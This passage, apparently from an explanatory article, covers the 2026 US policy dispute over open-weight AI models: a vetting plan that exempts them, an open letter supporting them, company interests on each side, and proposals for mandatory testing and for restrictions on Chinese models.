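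The federal government, by contrast, plans to leave open-weight models out of its review, even though a check before release matters most for them. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the voluntary review would exclude open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, although open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities improve sharply.

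### The dispute over regulation

The July 2026 letter had 25 signatories when it appeared (Lichtenberg, 2026). CBS News later counted more than 70, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. They acknowledge the risks but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

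Many of them would profit from this. Nvidia sells chips, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open-weight models create demand for chips well beyond a few large AI companies. Microsoft and Amazon sell the computing power to run the models. Many of the smaller companies build products on models they don't have to pay to train.

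Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest, because they make their money by selling access to closed models. In July, both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, said stricter scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature conflicts less with its warnings than it might seem, because the company has released open-weight models and said it supports openness within a national framework. But it hasn't explained how the framework would work.

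Amodei says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Astral Codex Ten notes that he supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and that the industry expects leading ones to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. A mandatory test with a strict absolute limit could therefore work much like a ban on the strongest open-weight models.

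Commercial interest is a reason to examine both sides' claims carefully, but it doesn't make either side wrong. Amodei and the letter's signatories both support rigorous evaluation, but they differ over when evidence should lead to restrictions. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but with an open-weight model those harms would come after the weights are public. Amodei wants tests to reveal the danger before release, but those tests can't yet predict harm reliably.

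AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies using this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would give outside evaluators a say before release, although the schedule could create pressure to pass each model on time.

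Recent proposals in Washington focus more on where a model comes from. In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times. The administration was also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Neither measure would require testing or stop an attacker from downloading a model. Amodei says mandatory testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks Beijing might agree to limited cooperation because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten China too.
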